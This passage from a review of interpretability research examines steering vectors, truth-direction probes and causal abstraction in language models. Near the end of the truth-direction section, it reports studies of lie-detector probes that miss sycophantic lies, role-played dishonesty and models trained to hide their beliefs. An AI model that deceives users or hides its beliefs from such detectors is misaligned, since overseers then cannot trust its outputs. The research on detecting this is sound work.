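For the last column, the researchers ran each question under two prompts, one asking for a truthful answer and one for an untruthful answer, and added the difference between the two activations. This takes more than three times as much computation and produces most of the improvement. In the smaller model, the fixed vector gains 3.1 points and these question-specific vectors gain 16.9.

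That gap matters for the theory because only the fixed vector tests whether a single honesty direction works for every question. It helps, but much less than a vector that can change with the question. We would expect this if the most effective direction varies from text to text, as it can in the middle layers of a network. The experiment is more impressive as a practical result, since Zou and colleagues found that asking the model to be truthful did not raise its accuracy.

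### Why a good detector can be a poor steering vector

Zou and colleagues recommend testing whether a direction predicts the concept, whether adding it changes the model's behavior, whether removing it impairs the model's performance, and whether putting it back restores that performance. They applied the first three tests to "utility", meaning how desirable a described situation is, and compared several ways of computing the direction.

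The direction from logistic regression, a standard linear probe, classified situations most accurately but had little or no effect on the model's text, so accurate classification does not guarantee that a direction can steer the model. The difference between the two class averages did best overall.

A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose formal prompts raise the first coordinate by 4 on average and the second by 0.1. The first coordinate is noisy, with a variance of 4, while the second is very steady, with a variance of 0.001. If the noise is normally distributed, independent between coordinates and equally large in both classes, the best linear classifier divides each difference by its variance:

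4 / 4 = 1 and 0.1 / 0.001 = 100

The classifier's direction is (1, 100), so it relies almost entirely on the second coordinate. The difference of means is (4, 0.1), the average change that formal prompts actually produce. Adding a multiple of (1, 100) instead would move the activation to a place where formal prompts never take it. When the noise is correlated between coordinates, the classifier multiplies the difference by the inverse of the noise covariance. (The causal inner product of Park and colleagues also uses an inverse covariance, but that of the vocabulary's output vectors.)

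### Steering compared with prompting

The obvious alternative to steering a model is to prompt it. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on lists of 500 concepts, using two layers each of the open models Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each concept had 144 training examples. GPT-4o mini wrote the half that contained the concept, and Gemma wrote the half that did not.

To test steering, they gave the model ordinary instructions and tried to make it work the concept into its answers. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 on three points: whether it included the concept, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

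score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

For example, scores of 1, 2 and 2 give 3 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5. If any of the three scores is zero, the overall score is zero, so forcing in the concept doesn't help if the output becomes gibberish. The researchers tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, chose the one that scored best on half the instructions, and reported its score on the other half.

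They also tested how well each method detects a concept in text. They measured this as the chance that a random passage with the concept gets a higher reading than a random passage without it, so guessing would give 0.5. The figures are averages over models and layers.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, an inexpensive form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
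| ReFT-r1, a direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder latent | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting steered far better than any added vector. The probe and the difference of means detected concepts equally well, but the probe steered less than half as well, which agrees with the earlier result on utility. High detection scores are not very informative here, because a classifier that only counts words scored 0.914.

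The version of Zou and colleagues' method in this comparison scored only 0.127 for steering. However, Wu and colleagues paired their training examples at random, so in about half the pairs both examples came from the same class, and the difference between them contained only noise. In the honesty experiment, by contrast, each pair had opposite instructions.

The success of prompting is weak evidence against the linear representation hypothesis, because a prompt can affect every layer and the developers trained these models to follow prompts. The comparison between ReFT-r1 and the usual method, the difference of means, is more relevant. In the steering test, both methods add a multiple of one fixed vector at the same layer, yet ReFT-r1 scores more than twice as high. Much of the weakness of the difference of means therefore comes from the direction it finds rather than from a limit on what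 one direction can do.

Wu and colleagues took their concepts from automatic descriptions of autoencoder latents, which tend to be about particular words and miss more abstract ideas. Their ranking may not hold for traits such as honesty. They also suspected that bad descriptions partly caused the autoencoders' low score.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, followed up on this suspicion. They labeled latents using posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They looked for latents that were active in posts with a given tag and inactive elsewhere, then removed those that seemed unlikely to affect the output. Steering with the remaining latents came close to the LoRA score from AxBench but stayed below prompting. This result shows that some latents steer well once they have the right label. It doesn't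 show that an autoencoder has a useful latent for any concept one might choose, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the most promising matches.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

Average scores can hide large differences between inputs. Suppose a formality vector raises the log-odds of a formal answer by 3 on 60 percent of inputs and lowers them by 2 on the rest. The average change is +1, so the vector appears to work, although it makes the model less formal on 40 percent of inputs.

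According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Tan and colleagues found in 2024 that steering often had inconsistent or negligible effects, and that on some inputs it had the opposite of the intended effect. Some behaviors were impossible to steer. Reliability depended heavily on the dataset, and vectors often worked less well when the prompts changed.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* then investigates the cause using 36 sets of two-choice questions about the behavior and personality of Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences between paired prompts pointed in similar directions, and also when the positive and negative activations were well separated along the steering vector.

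In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) extended this to 38 datasets and six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. Following Tan and colleagues, they let m be the logit of the desired answer minus the logit of the undesired one. They applied the vector at several strengths and fitted a straight line to the average m, whose slope is the steerability. For instance, if the average m rises from 0.2 to 1.0 as the strength goes from 0 to 1, the slope is 0.8.

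Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖v‖² / (total variance of positive activations + total variance of negative activations)

Within each model, the correlation between this ratio and steerability was between 0.69 and 0.82. Across all models it was 0.76, which corresponds to 58 percent of the variance, and controlling for the dataset or the layer hardly changed it. The average cosine between v and the individual differences correlated with steerability nearly as strongly. Since a cosine doesn't depend on vector length, the result is probably not just that longer vectors have larger effects.

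To find out why separation matters, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations from many overlapping feature directions and designated one as the target. They computed steering vectors in the usual way and measured the cosine between each vector and the target direction. The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with this cosine. The ratio was only weakly related to the number of other active features (−0.33) and unrelated to how much the feature directions overlapped. So it mainly measures whether the subtraction produced a vector in the right direction.

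This experiment also weakens the explanation in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, which concludes that steering fails because a single vector is too simple to approximate behaviors that the model represents non-linearly. In the artificial data, every feature is linear by construction, yet noise from other features can still ruin the vector. Poor separation in a real model is therefore compatible with either explanation. Adding more prompt pairs would help to tell them apart, because averaging over more pairs reduces random noise but does not make a non-linear representation linear. More pairs would not remove a systematic difference between the prompts, such as length.

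Researchers can use the signal-to-noise ratio to predict from recorded activations how well steering will work before they try it. Because the ratio is measured rather than derived from a theory of training, they can't use it to predict which concepts will separate well in a model they haven't examined. Bhattarai and Alhanai tested only multiple-choice answers and vectors made with the standard method, and they caution that a third factor could cause both good separation and good steering.

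### Different vectors, same behavior

Even a vector that steers perfectly may not be the model's own representation of the trait. Suppose the residual stream has two entries and the output depends only on the first. Adding (1, 0) then has the same effect on every text as adding (1, 5), although the two vectors are 79 degrees apart. No experiment on the model's outputs could show which one is the model's own formality vector, so in statistical terms that vector is not identifiable from the outputs.

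Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, generalize this argument. For a small push, the change in the output logits is approximately αJv, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation. If there is a vector n with Jn = 0, then

J(v + cn) = Jv

for any number c. So v has infinitely many equivalents that point in other directions.

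The algebra is correct, but the proof requires such a vector n to exist. A typical model has about 4,000 entries in its stream and 50,000 words in its vocabulary, so J has far more rows than columns and may have no such vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath cite research suggesting that outputs are sensitive to relatively few directions. This makes it plausible that many directions have small effects, but the proof requires directions with no effect. The proof also relies on a linear approximation, which may not hold for the strong pushes researchers use in practice. Finally, J differs between texts, so the same direction would have to leave the output unchanged for all of them.

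In a second argument, Venkatesh and Kurapath transform the activations and change the next layer's weights to compensate. As with the cosines in the section on "king" and "queen", this shows that a vector depends on the choice of coordinates. It doesn't show that one model with fixed weights has two equivalent vectors.

They made steering vectors for formality, politeness and humor in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 50 pairs of prompts per trait. They then added a random perpendicular vector, p, to each steering vector, v, and compared the texts produced with v and v + p. They scored each text from 0 to 1 using lists of formal, polite and humorous words, together with features such as sentence length. The scores for v and v + p differed on average by 0.08 standard deviations in Qwen and 0.10 in Llama, well below their limit of 0.2 for a negligible difference.

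This agreement means little unless v changed the scores, because two vectors that have no effect will agree perfectly. Venkatesh and Kurapath report trait scores without steering only in a plot for formality, and their other results give reason to doubt that v had an effect. Steering with p alone, a random direction, was 96 to 101 percent as effective as steering with v. According to their theory, an invisible vector should have no effect by itself. So either p was invisible and v did no better than no steering, or p changed the trait, in which case it wasn't invisible and the theory does not explain the result.

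Direct measurements of the logits show that p was visible. In Qwen, adding p to v shifted the logits 75 to 90 percent as far as replacing v with a random vector of the same length. In Llama, it shifted them 49 to 65 percent as far. The results also fail two of the researchers' own criteria. They expected the scores under v and v + p to be highly correlated, but the correlations ranged from 0.02 to 0.41 in their larger runs. When they repeated the comparison with four kinds of prompts, including emails and medical topics, the differences exceeded their limit of 0.2 standard deviations in all 24 cases, ranging from 0.21 to 0.63.

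The experiments therefore add little to the algebra. At most they suggest that a random push seldom changes a formality score, which is easy to believe, since most directions have nothing to do with formality. But the push may change other aspects of the output. If the second coordinate in the example controlled the topic, (1, 0) and (1, 5) would get the same formality score but produce very different texts. Checking more aspects of the output would then rule out one of the two vectors.

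The comparison of training prompts in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* is better evidence that different vectors can have the same effect, because some of the behaviors it tests do respond to steering. Seven ways of phrasing the prompts gave vectors that pointed in clearly different directions for the same behavior but performed about equally well overall. The vectors may still share a component that produces the effect. For example, (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 2) have a cosine similarity of only 0.2, but if the model responds only to the first coordinate, they steer it identically.

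Researchers can also examine the activations. In the two-coordinate example, they could record whether formal prompts usually shift the activation by (1, 0) or by (1, 5). The difference of means has exactly one value for a given set of prompts, but it only measures how the activations change, and part of that change may have no effect on the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath show that stronger assumptions, such as statistical independence between traits, would determine a unique direction. They concede that independence is an idealization, since formal text also tends to be polite.

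### Steering vectors and autoencoder latents

If steering vectors and sparse autoencoders both find a model's true features, their directions should match. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla tested this on 950 concepts, some from AxBench and some from a security collection. Four steering methods each produced a vector for every concept at five layers of Gemma-2-2B. Shukla then decomposed each vector into autoencoder latents and checked whether the concept's latents were among the 20 most prominent.

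The success rate was at most 0.4 percent, or about 4 concepts in 950. None of the 20 combinations of method and layer did significantly better than chance. A random choice of 20 latents from a list of 16,000 would include one particular latent for about 1 concept in 950.

Shukla presents this as a test of the linear representation hypothesis applied to steering. But the prediction also assumes that the autoencoder has found the concept's direction and that somebody has labeled the right latent. The failure shows that at least one of these three assumptions is wrong for most of the concepts, but not which one.

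Independent evidence also counts against the autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose compared autoencoders trained with different seeds, and their results suggest that any one list of latents probably omits many features. Jørgensen and Hansen's results suggest that wrong labels caused much of the trouble in AxBench, the source of many of Shukla's concepts. The decomposition itself may be unreliable too. An encoder is trained on activations, but a steering vector is a difference between activations, so it can contain a decrease in a feature as well as an increase. A standard encoder cannot represent a decrease, because ReLU and its variants never give a latent a negative strength.

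Shukla also found evidence against the steering vectors computed from a formula, without training. These vectors did seem to align with certain latents, but the latents mostly represented formatting and syntax. One would expect this contamination from subtracting averages when the two sets of texts differ in more than the concept. In AxBench's training data, GPT-4o mini wrote the texts with the concept and Gemma wrote those without it, so a vector computed from those texts would include the difference between the two models' styles.

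The vectors that Shukla trained by gradient descent had the strongest effect on behavior and were nearly perpendicular to the concept's latents. Because these vectors clearly affect the output, the mismatch is mainly evidence that the labeled latents do not fully account for the concept. But the vectors may also be a poor account of it, because training rewards any direction that produces the desired text, including one that the model never uses by itself.

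On balance, the test casts more doubt on the labeled autoencoder latents than on steering as a technique, and it gives good reason not to treat a difference of means as a pure representation of a concept. Jørgensen and Hansen's latents would allow a fairer comparison, because their labels come from human-tagged text and the latents have been shown to steer the model toward those labels. If steering vectors for the same topics still pointed in different directions from these latents, bad labels could no longer explain the mismatch. Researchers would then have to consider whether a model has several directions for one topic, or whether one of the two methods changes the output through a mechanism the model does not normally use.

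## Truth directions: when does an activation represent something?

Steering a model toward honesty assumes that honesty has a direction in activation space. Researchers have also looked for a direction that separates true statements from false ones. Language models learn from text that contains mistakes, so a model may write something false even when its activations hold the information it needs to answer correctly. A researcher with a reliable truth direction could check the activations instead of trusting the model's output.

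### A search without labels

A researcher can train a probe on statements that people have labeled true or false, but only where people know the answers. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, therefore looked for truth without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, uses the fact that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values:

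1. Turn each yes-or-no question into two texts. "Are cats mammals?" becomes x⁺, which ends in "Yes", and x⁻, which ends in "No".
2. Record an activation for each text. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from the first and the average "No" activation from the second, so that the probe can't simply detect which word came last.
3. Train a linear probe that turns each activation into a probability p that the text is true.

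Training minimizes the average over all questions of

loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + [the smaller of p(x⁺) and p(x⁻)]²

The first term penalizes inconsistency. It is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, but a probe that always outputs 0.5 would achieve that too. The second term penalizes lack of confidence. It adds 0.25 to the loss for that probe, and only 0.01 for one that outputs 0.9 and 0.1. The loss stays the same if the probe swaps "true" and "false", so Burns and colleagues scored both versions and reported the better one.

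They tested six models on ten datasets. Across the five models that had not already trained on most of the datasets, the probes were right 71.2 percent of the time, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers, after a correction for favoring one option, and 83.7 percent for probes trained on labels. In another test, they put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This reduced the accuracy of one model's answers from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the probe's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. The probe seemed to detect something that did not depend on what the model would write.

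### Any feature can be consistent

Burns and colleagues gave a theoretical reason to expect the method to find truth, which was that few other features of a model would be consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss does not favor truth at all. Take any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question mentions an animal. Let h be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, and set

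p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h

The two probabilities always add up to one, and the smaller is always zero, so the loss is zero. They also proved that one can convert any probe into a probe for an arbitrary property without changing a slightly corrected version of the loss.

The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training would find them. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues ran several experiments. In one experiment, they gave Chinchilla-70B movie reviews with the answer "positive" or "negative", and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes identified a review's sentiment well without the extra words, but adding them reduced accuracy on sentiment to 50 percent, and many training runs produced a probe that identified the random word perfectly.

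A direction for the random word alone could not have produced this result, because both texts in a pair contain the same random word and would get the same probability, which violates consistency. The probe needs a direction for the exclusive-or of the random word and the answer. Chinchilla evidently had one, even though this combination is useless, whereas Othello networks seem to lack a direction for disc color.

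In the next, more realistic experiment, the prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice about whether the review was positive or negative. The probes learned Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment, though Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may only have detected whether the prompt's two sentiment words matched. In a third experiment, the prompt explained that Alice always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the training runs produced a probe that followed Alice on companies and was accurate on other topics.

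Adding more rules of logic would probably not solve this problem, because a character's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. Text on the internet comes from people with many different beliefs, and representing those beliefs helps a model predict the text. Farquhar and colleagues also found that principal component analysis of the contrast pairs, which ignores consistency, made predictions similar to those of the consistency search. So the method recovered correct answers in many cases, but not because of the theory behind it.

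### Statements that contain "not"

A probe trained on labels for one feature may instead detect another feature that correlates with it. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained small non-linear probes on LLaMA 30B, following work by Azaria and Mitchell. After training on statements about topics such as animals and inventions, the probes classified scientific facts with 81 to 83 percent accuracy. On negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", they scored 37 to 41 percent, worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53 to 60 percent.

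A score below 50 percent suggests that the probes had detected something other than truth, possibly association between words. "Earth", "orbit" and "sun" are associated whether or not the sentence contains "not", so a probe that detected association would get negated statements wrong.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used simpler and less ambiguous statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France". They took activations from the punctuation at the end of each statement, because swapping activations there changed whether the model labeled the statement "TRUE" or "FALSE". In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements about cities differed along one direction, and their negations along another. The two directions were opposite in early layers, then perpendicular, then aligned in later layers.

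This alignment helps probes transfer between datasets. In LLaMA-2-13B and 70B, probes trained only on comparisons between numbers were over 95 percent accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. The two kinds of statement have little in common apart from being true or false, so this is good evidence for a fairly general feature. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on text without factual claims, in which the last token was either likely or unlikely. These probes classified truth poorly, so the feature is not simply how probable the text is.

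In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) tested how well truth probes transfer to negated statements at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. They measured AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement higher than a random false one. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on plain statements about cities had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones, which means they scored the false statement higher in almost every pair. The same kind of probe transferred well in the middle layers. An earlier study of layer 12 had proposed that truth occupies two dimensions, one that reverses under negation and one that does not. Poulis and colleagues found that the first dominates before that layer and the second after it, so the two-dimensional account describes a transition between the two.

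Depth does not explain the earlier failure, because Levinstein and Herrmann probed layers 52, 56 and 60 (the last) of LLaMA 30B. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that transfer to negated statements depends more on the model than on the probe, and compared models of increasing ability. Poulis and colleagues report that the probes in that study transferred well across simple logical changes but less well to harder question sets. The quality of the statements may matter too, since Marks and Tegmark considered the earlier datasets confusing.

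### Making a model treat a false statement as true

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the model uses the direction. They asked LLaMA-2-13B to label statements about Spanish words and let m be the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". They then added the truth direction to the activations of false statements and calculated

effect = (m after the push − m before) / (m for true statements − m before)

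An effect of 1 means the model labeled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it did true ones. The reverse test subtracted the direction from the activations of true statements.

| Statements used to find the direction | Method | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Cities and their negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 |
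| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 |

Logistic regression again found a direction that detects truth well but steers the model poorly. The last row is more troubling because the direction for likely text detects truth poorly, yet it makes the model accept false statements almost as effectively as the direction from cities does. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this is because truth and probability are strongly correlated (0.95) for these Spanish statements. For negated translations, the correlation is −0.89, so repeating the intervention on them would show whether the model's answers depend on truth or on probability.

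### Why training might produce a truth direction

The training objective doesn't include truth, so a theory has to explain why a model would compute whether a statement is true. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that false statements tend to occur near other false statements. A model that recognizes as false the claim that the moon landing was a hoax can then assign a higher probability to "the Earth is flat" as the next sentence.

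Their evidence from real text is limited. In a collection of news articles, 2.1 percent of the events with a definite label were labeled false, and two events from the same article were both labeled false about twice as often as expected by chance. But such labels usually record whether an event took place according to the text. If an article correctly reports that someone did not resign, the resignation would be labeled false even though the article's statement is true.

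The theory itself uses an artificial language. Each example contains a subject and its attribute, such as "capital of France" and "Paris", followed by another subject and attribute. With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. When there are many possible attributes, knowing which case applies saves the model

−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

bits in predicting the second attribute. This is 1 bit when ρ is 0.5 and only 0.08 bits when ρ is 0.99.

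Ravfogel and colleagues show how a transformer with one layer can detect the difference. After reading the first pair, the model adds a vector for the attribute it has memorized and subtracts a vector for the attribute it has just read. If the statement is true, the two cancel. Suppose the first coordinate holds something unrelated, the second stands for Paris and the third for Rome:

- Paris is the capital of France (true): (1, 0, 0)
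- Rome is the capital of France (false): (1, 1, −1)
- Paris is the capital of Italy (false): (1, −1, 1)

Before normalization, the vector for the true statement lies exactly halfway between the vectors for the two false ones, so no linear probe can separate it from them. Normalization divides each vector by its length. The first coordinate stays at 1 for the true statement but shrinks to 0.58 for both false ones, so a linear probe can tell them apart. The shrinking also makes the model's next prediction less confident after a false statement, which is useful because the next attribute is likely to be wrong as well. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, in their simplified model, truth is linearly readable only with normalization.

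In simulations with ρ at 0.99, a network memorized the correct attributes within about 1,000 training batches, but truth became linearly readable only after about 7,500. Small transformers trained on English sentences learned these in the same order. The simplified theory also predicts a truth direction when the training data contain no false statements, but the fully trained networks did not develop one from such data.

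Some of the theory's predictions hold in Llama 3 8B. The correct completion of a factual statement was about 4.5 times less likely after false sentences than after true ones. Adding the difference between the average activations for true and false sentences tended to raise the correct completion's probability again. This doesn't establish that Llama uses the mechanism in the theory, which Ravfogel and colleagues present as one possibility among several. They also studied one type of fact at a time, so the theory doesn't yet explain why a direction learned from numbers would work on Spanish words.

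### Where truth directions stop working

Poulis and colleagues tested harder statements, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. Probes trained on plain statements about cities transferred poorly to these, although the facts were of the same kind. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, close to guessing, whereas a probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82. A probe could therefore partly read truth from the activations for longer lists, but along a different direction. Arithmetic with two or three operations gave similar results. Adding the question "Is the following correct?" to the prompt also changed the truth direction for simple facts, making it almost perpendicular to the one without the question.

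In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) compared truth in definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on any of the five transferred well to the others, but they barely detected sycophantic lies, in which the model gives up its original answer to agree with the user. Post-training, which turns a raw model into a chat assistant, seems to be partly responsible. Probes trained on the other kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the raw model and 0.62 in the chat model.

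The probes also failed when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest. Ying and colleagues counted true statements as lies in this case, because the user expected false ones. A probe that tracks literal truth should therefore score 0, and one that tracks whether a statement meets the user's expectations should score 1. The probes scored about 0.55, so they tracked neither.

A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each of them, which Ying and colleagues take as proof that a general truth direction exists. They propose that models have truth directions at every level of generality. However, the general direction may just be a combination of narrower ones, a possibility they also consider. If one coordinate marks factual errors and another marks sycophantic lies, a probe along (1, 1) will detect both, even if the model has no feature common to the two. Interventions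 in Llama 3.1 8B are consistent with this explanation. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised the log-odds of correct answers over incorrect ones by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered them by 0.07. Both effects are small, and the test contained only factual questions.

Ying and colleagues could also predict how well a probe transfers to new data from the angle between its direction and that of a probe trained on the new data. Ordinary cosines explained 56 percent of the variation, and cosines weighted by the covariance of the new data explained 98 percent. The weighted cosine has the advantage of not depending on the choice of coordinates, but it also equals the correlation between the two probes' readings on the new data. Since the second probe is almost always right on that data, a probe that agrees with it will also score well, so the close fit follows mostly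 from how the weighted cosine is defined.

Two more studies test the probes as lie detectors. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, 2026) had three models play characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists, and collected 8,916 responses. Many of the eight probes they tested failed, especially at telling correct from incorrect answers by the same character. Cooney (*Did you lie?*, 2026) used 13 models trained to hide beliefs that their written reasoning reveals. All detectors that relied on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. A judge that read the reasoning reached 82 percent balanced accuracy, partly because the beliefs were selected for being readable there.

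### Information, use and the possibility of error

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding has proposed three conditions for an activation to represent a property. The activation must carry information about the property, the system must use that information, and the activation must be able to misrepresent the property.

Carrying information about something is a weak requirement for representing it. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out that by this standard a person's heart rate represents their excitement. Information also doesn't determine what a state is about, because one state can correlate with many things. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to edges also carries information about object boundaries and texture. Truth directions clearly carry information about whether simple factual statements are true, but so would a direction that tracked whether those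 statements are commonly believed.

The interventions show that models use truth directions in some tasks. LLaMA-2-13B uses the direction from the cities dataset when it labels statements, and Llama 3 8B appears to use a similar one when it completes factual sentences. Interventions have not shown that models use the general direction of Ying and colleagues. The direction for likely text also changes the model's labels, so the interventions don't settle whether the model is using the truth of a statement or the likelihood of its text.

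Whether a truth direction can misrepresent is largely untested. A probe might, for example, label as true the popular but false claim that people use only ten percent of their brains. The activation then misrepresents the claim if its content is truth, but not if its content is what most people believe. Marks and Tegmark used only uncontroversial statements, and they acknowledge that they cannot distinguish truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable". Their interventions make a model treat false statements as true, but this is an error about truth only if the direction stands for truth.

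Many philosophers decide what a state represents by asking what it is for, and a theory of training could help answer that question. Ravfogel and colleagues propose that the truth direction helps determine how much a language model relies on memorized facts in the rest of a text. On this account, a statement counts as true if it matches the most frequent version in the training data. If real models learn the direction this way, it represents agreement with most of the training text, and a reading of "true" would be correct even for a widespread myth.

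### What a belief would require

Calling the direction a belief requires more. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that a belief-like representation should be accurate, coherent, and uniform across subjects, and that the model should use it to produce its output. They treat all four as matters of degree.

Truth directions are accurate for simple facts but much less accurate for counting and long arithmetic. The lower accuracy is hard to interpret because Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models could answer those questions, and a model that has no answer has no belief for a probe to find.

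Coherence requires a probe's labels to be logically consistent, so a statement and its negation must get opposite labels. In the middle layers of some recent models, probes trained on plain statements about cities meet this requirement for negations and for pairs of statements joined by "and", though Levinstein and Herrmann's probes did not. Coherence alone can't establish belief, since Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe can label statements and their negations perfectly consistently while tracking an arbitrary property.

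The evidence is worst for uniformity. A single direction works for several kinds of simple statement but fails for sycophancy, role-played characters and counting. Some of these failures may arise because whether a sentence is true is a different question from whether the speaker is being honest. A model playing a conspiracy theorist could represent both the character's opinion and the facts. To read the model's own belief, a researcher has to know which of the two a probe has found, and these probes don't show that.

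Truth directions only partly meet the use criterion. A belief should influence a model's output in many situations, but researchers have mostly tested labeling tasks and short factual completions.

### The pragmatic view and its limits

Many neuroscientists use a simpler, pragmatic standard, counting a pattern of activity as a representation if researchers can reliably decode the expected information from it and if changing it alters behavior in the expected way. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe and largely adopt this standard in *Representation biases*. Truth directions meet both conditions for simple facts, at least in the models that Marks and Tegmark studied.

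The main objection is that the standard assumes the label is correct. If the true statements tested are also commonly believed, a direction for "commonly believed" would pass the same two tests and be mislabeled "truth". Someone who holds the pragmatic view can reasonably answer by adding cases where the two differ, such as popular myths and negated statements. But the standard then excludes only the alternatives that researchers have thought to test.

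Lampinen and colleagues raise a separate problem: researchers may never examine some representations. They describe a network trained to detect two properties of its input, one simple and one complex. The network learned both perfectly, but just before the output, the simple property accounted for over 50 percent of the variance in the activations and the complex one for about 5 percent. A method that looks for the largest differences will find the simple property first, just as the unsupervised probes found "Banana" and "Shed" before sentiment.

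Their extreme case is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. A system that worked this way could use information that nobody could decode from its activity without the key. There is no sign that language models do anything like this, but the example shows why failing to find a truth direction is weak evidence that a model doesn't keep track of truth.

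## Causal abstraction and the algorithms found in untrained networks

Most of the interventions described so far, such as pushing an activation toward "true", test one feature at a time. Causal abstraction tests a whole algorithm by checking whether a network and a simpler procedure respond alike to changes in their intermediate steps. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) presents it as a theoretical foundation for interpretability and restates many existing methods in its terms, including sparse autoencoders and steering. The theory is meant to establish when an experimental result justifies a claim about what a network computes, but it does not predict which features a network will learn or explain why training produces them.

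### Swapping a value between two inputs

One algorithm for adding three numbers, x + y + z, computes S = x + y and then adds z. Another computes T = y + z and then adds x. They always give the same answer, so no test of inputs and outputs can distinguish them, but an interchange intervention can. It runs the algorithm on a base input but replaces an intermediate value with the value computed from a different input, called the source. If the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 7), the S algorithm takes S = 9 from the source and outputs 9 + 3 = 12. The T algorithm takes T = 12 and outputs 1 + 12 = 13.

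Now take a network with two hidden units,

h = (x + y + z, x + y − z)

whose output is the activation of the first unit. The base gives (6, 0) and the source gives (16, 2). Neither unit holds S. Copying the first unit's activation from the source makes the output 16, and copying the second leaves it at 6, so neither swap matches either algorithm. But S does have a direction, u = (0.71, 0.71). To swap S, we move the base activation along u until it lies as far along that direction as the source does:

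h′ = h_base + [u · (h_source − h_base)] u

The result is (12, 6), so the output is 12, as the S algorithm predicts. No edit to this layer could make the network follow the T algorithm, because the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) both produce the activation (6, 0). With T = 12, the algorithm requires an output of 13 for the first input and 14 for the second.

An alignment assigns each variable of the algorithm to its own part of the network, with a rule for translating activations into values of the variable. It can leave parts of the network unassigned. The algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network if corresponding interventions always have corresponding results. Real networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report the interchange-intervention accuracy, or IIA:

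IIA = (swaps after which network and algorithm give the same output) / (all swaps tested)

On a balanced yes-or-no task, a useless alignment scores about 50 percent.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the definition with a network whose weights they chose by hand. The network takes two pairs of shapes and outputs whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the shapes match in both pairs or differ in both. Three shapes and four positions give 81 possible inputs, and 531,441 ways to combine a base input with two source inputs. The network matched the intended algorithm for all of them.

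### Searching for a subspace

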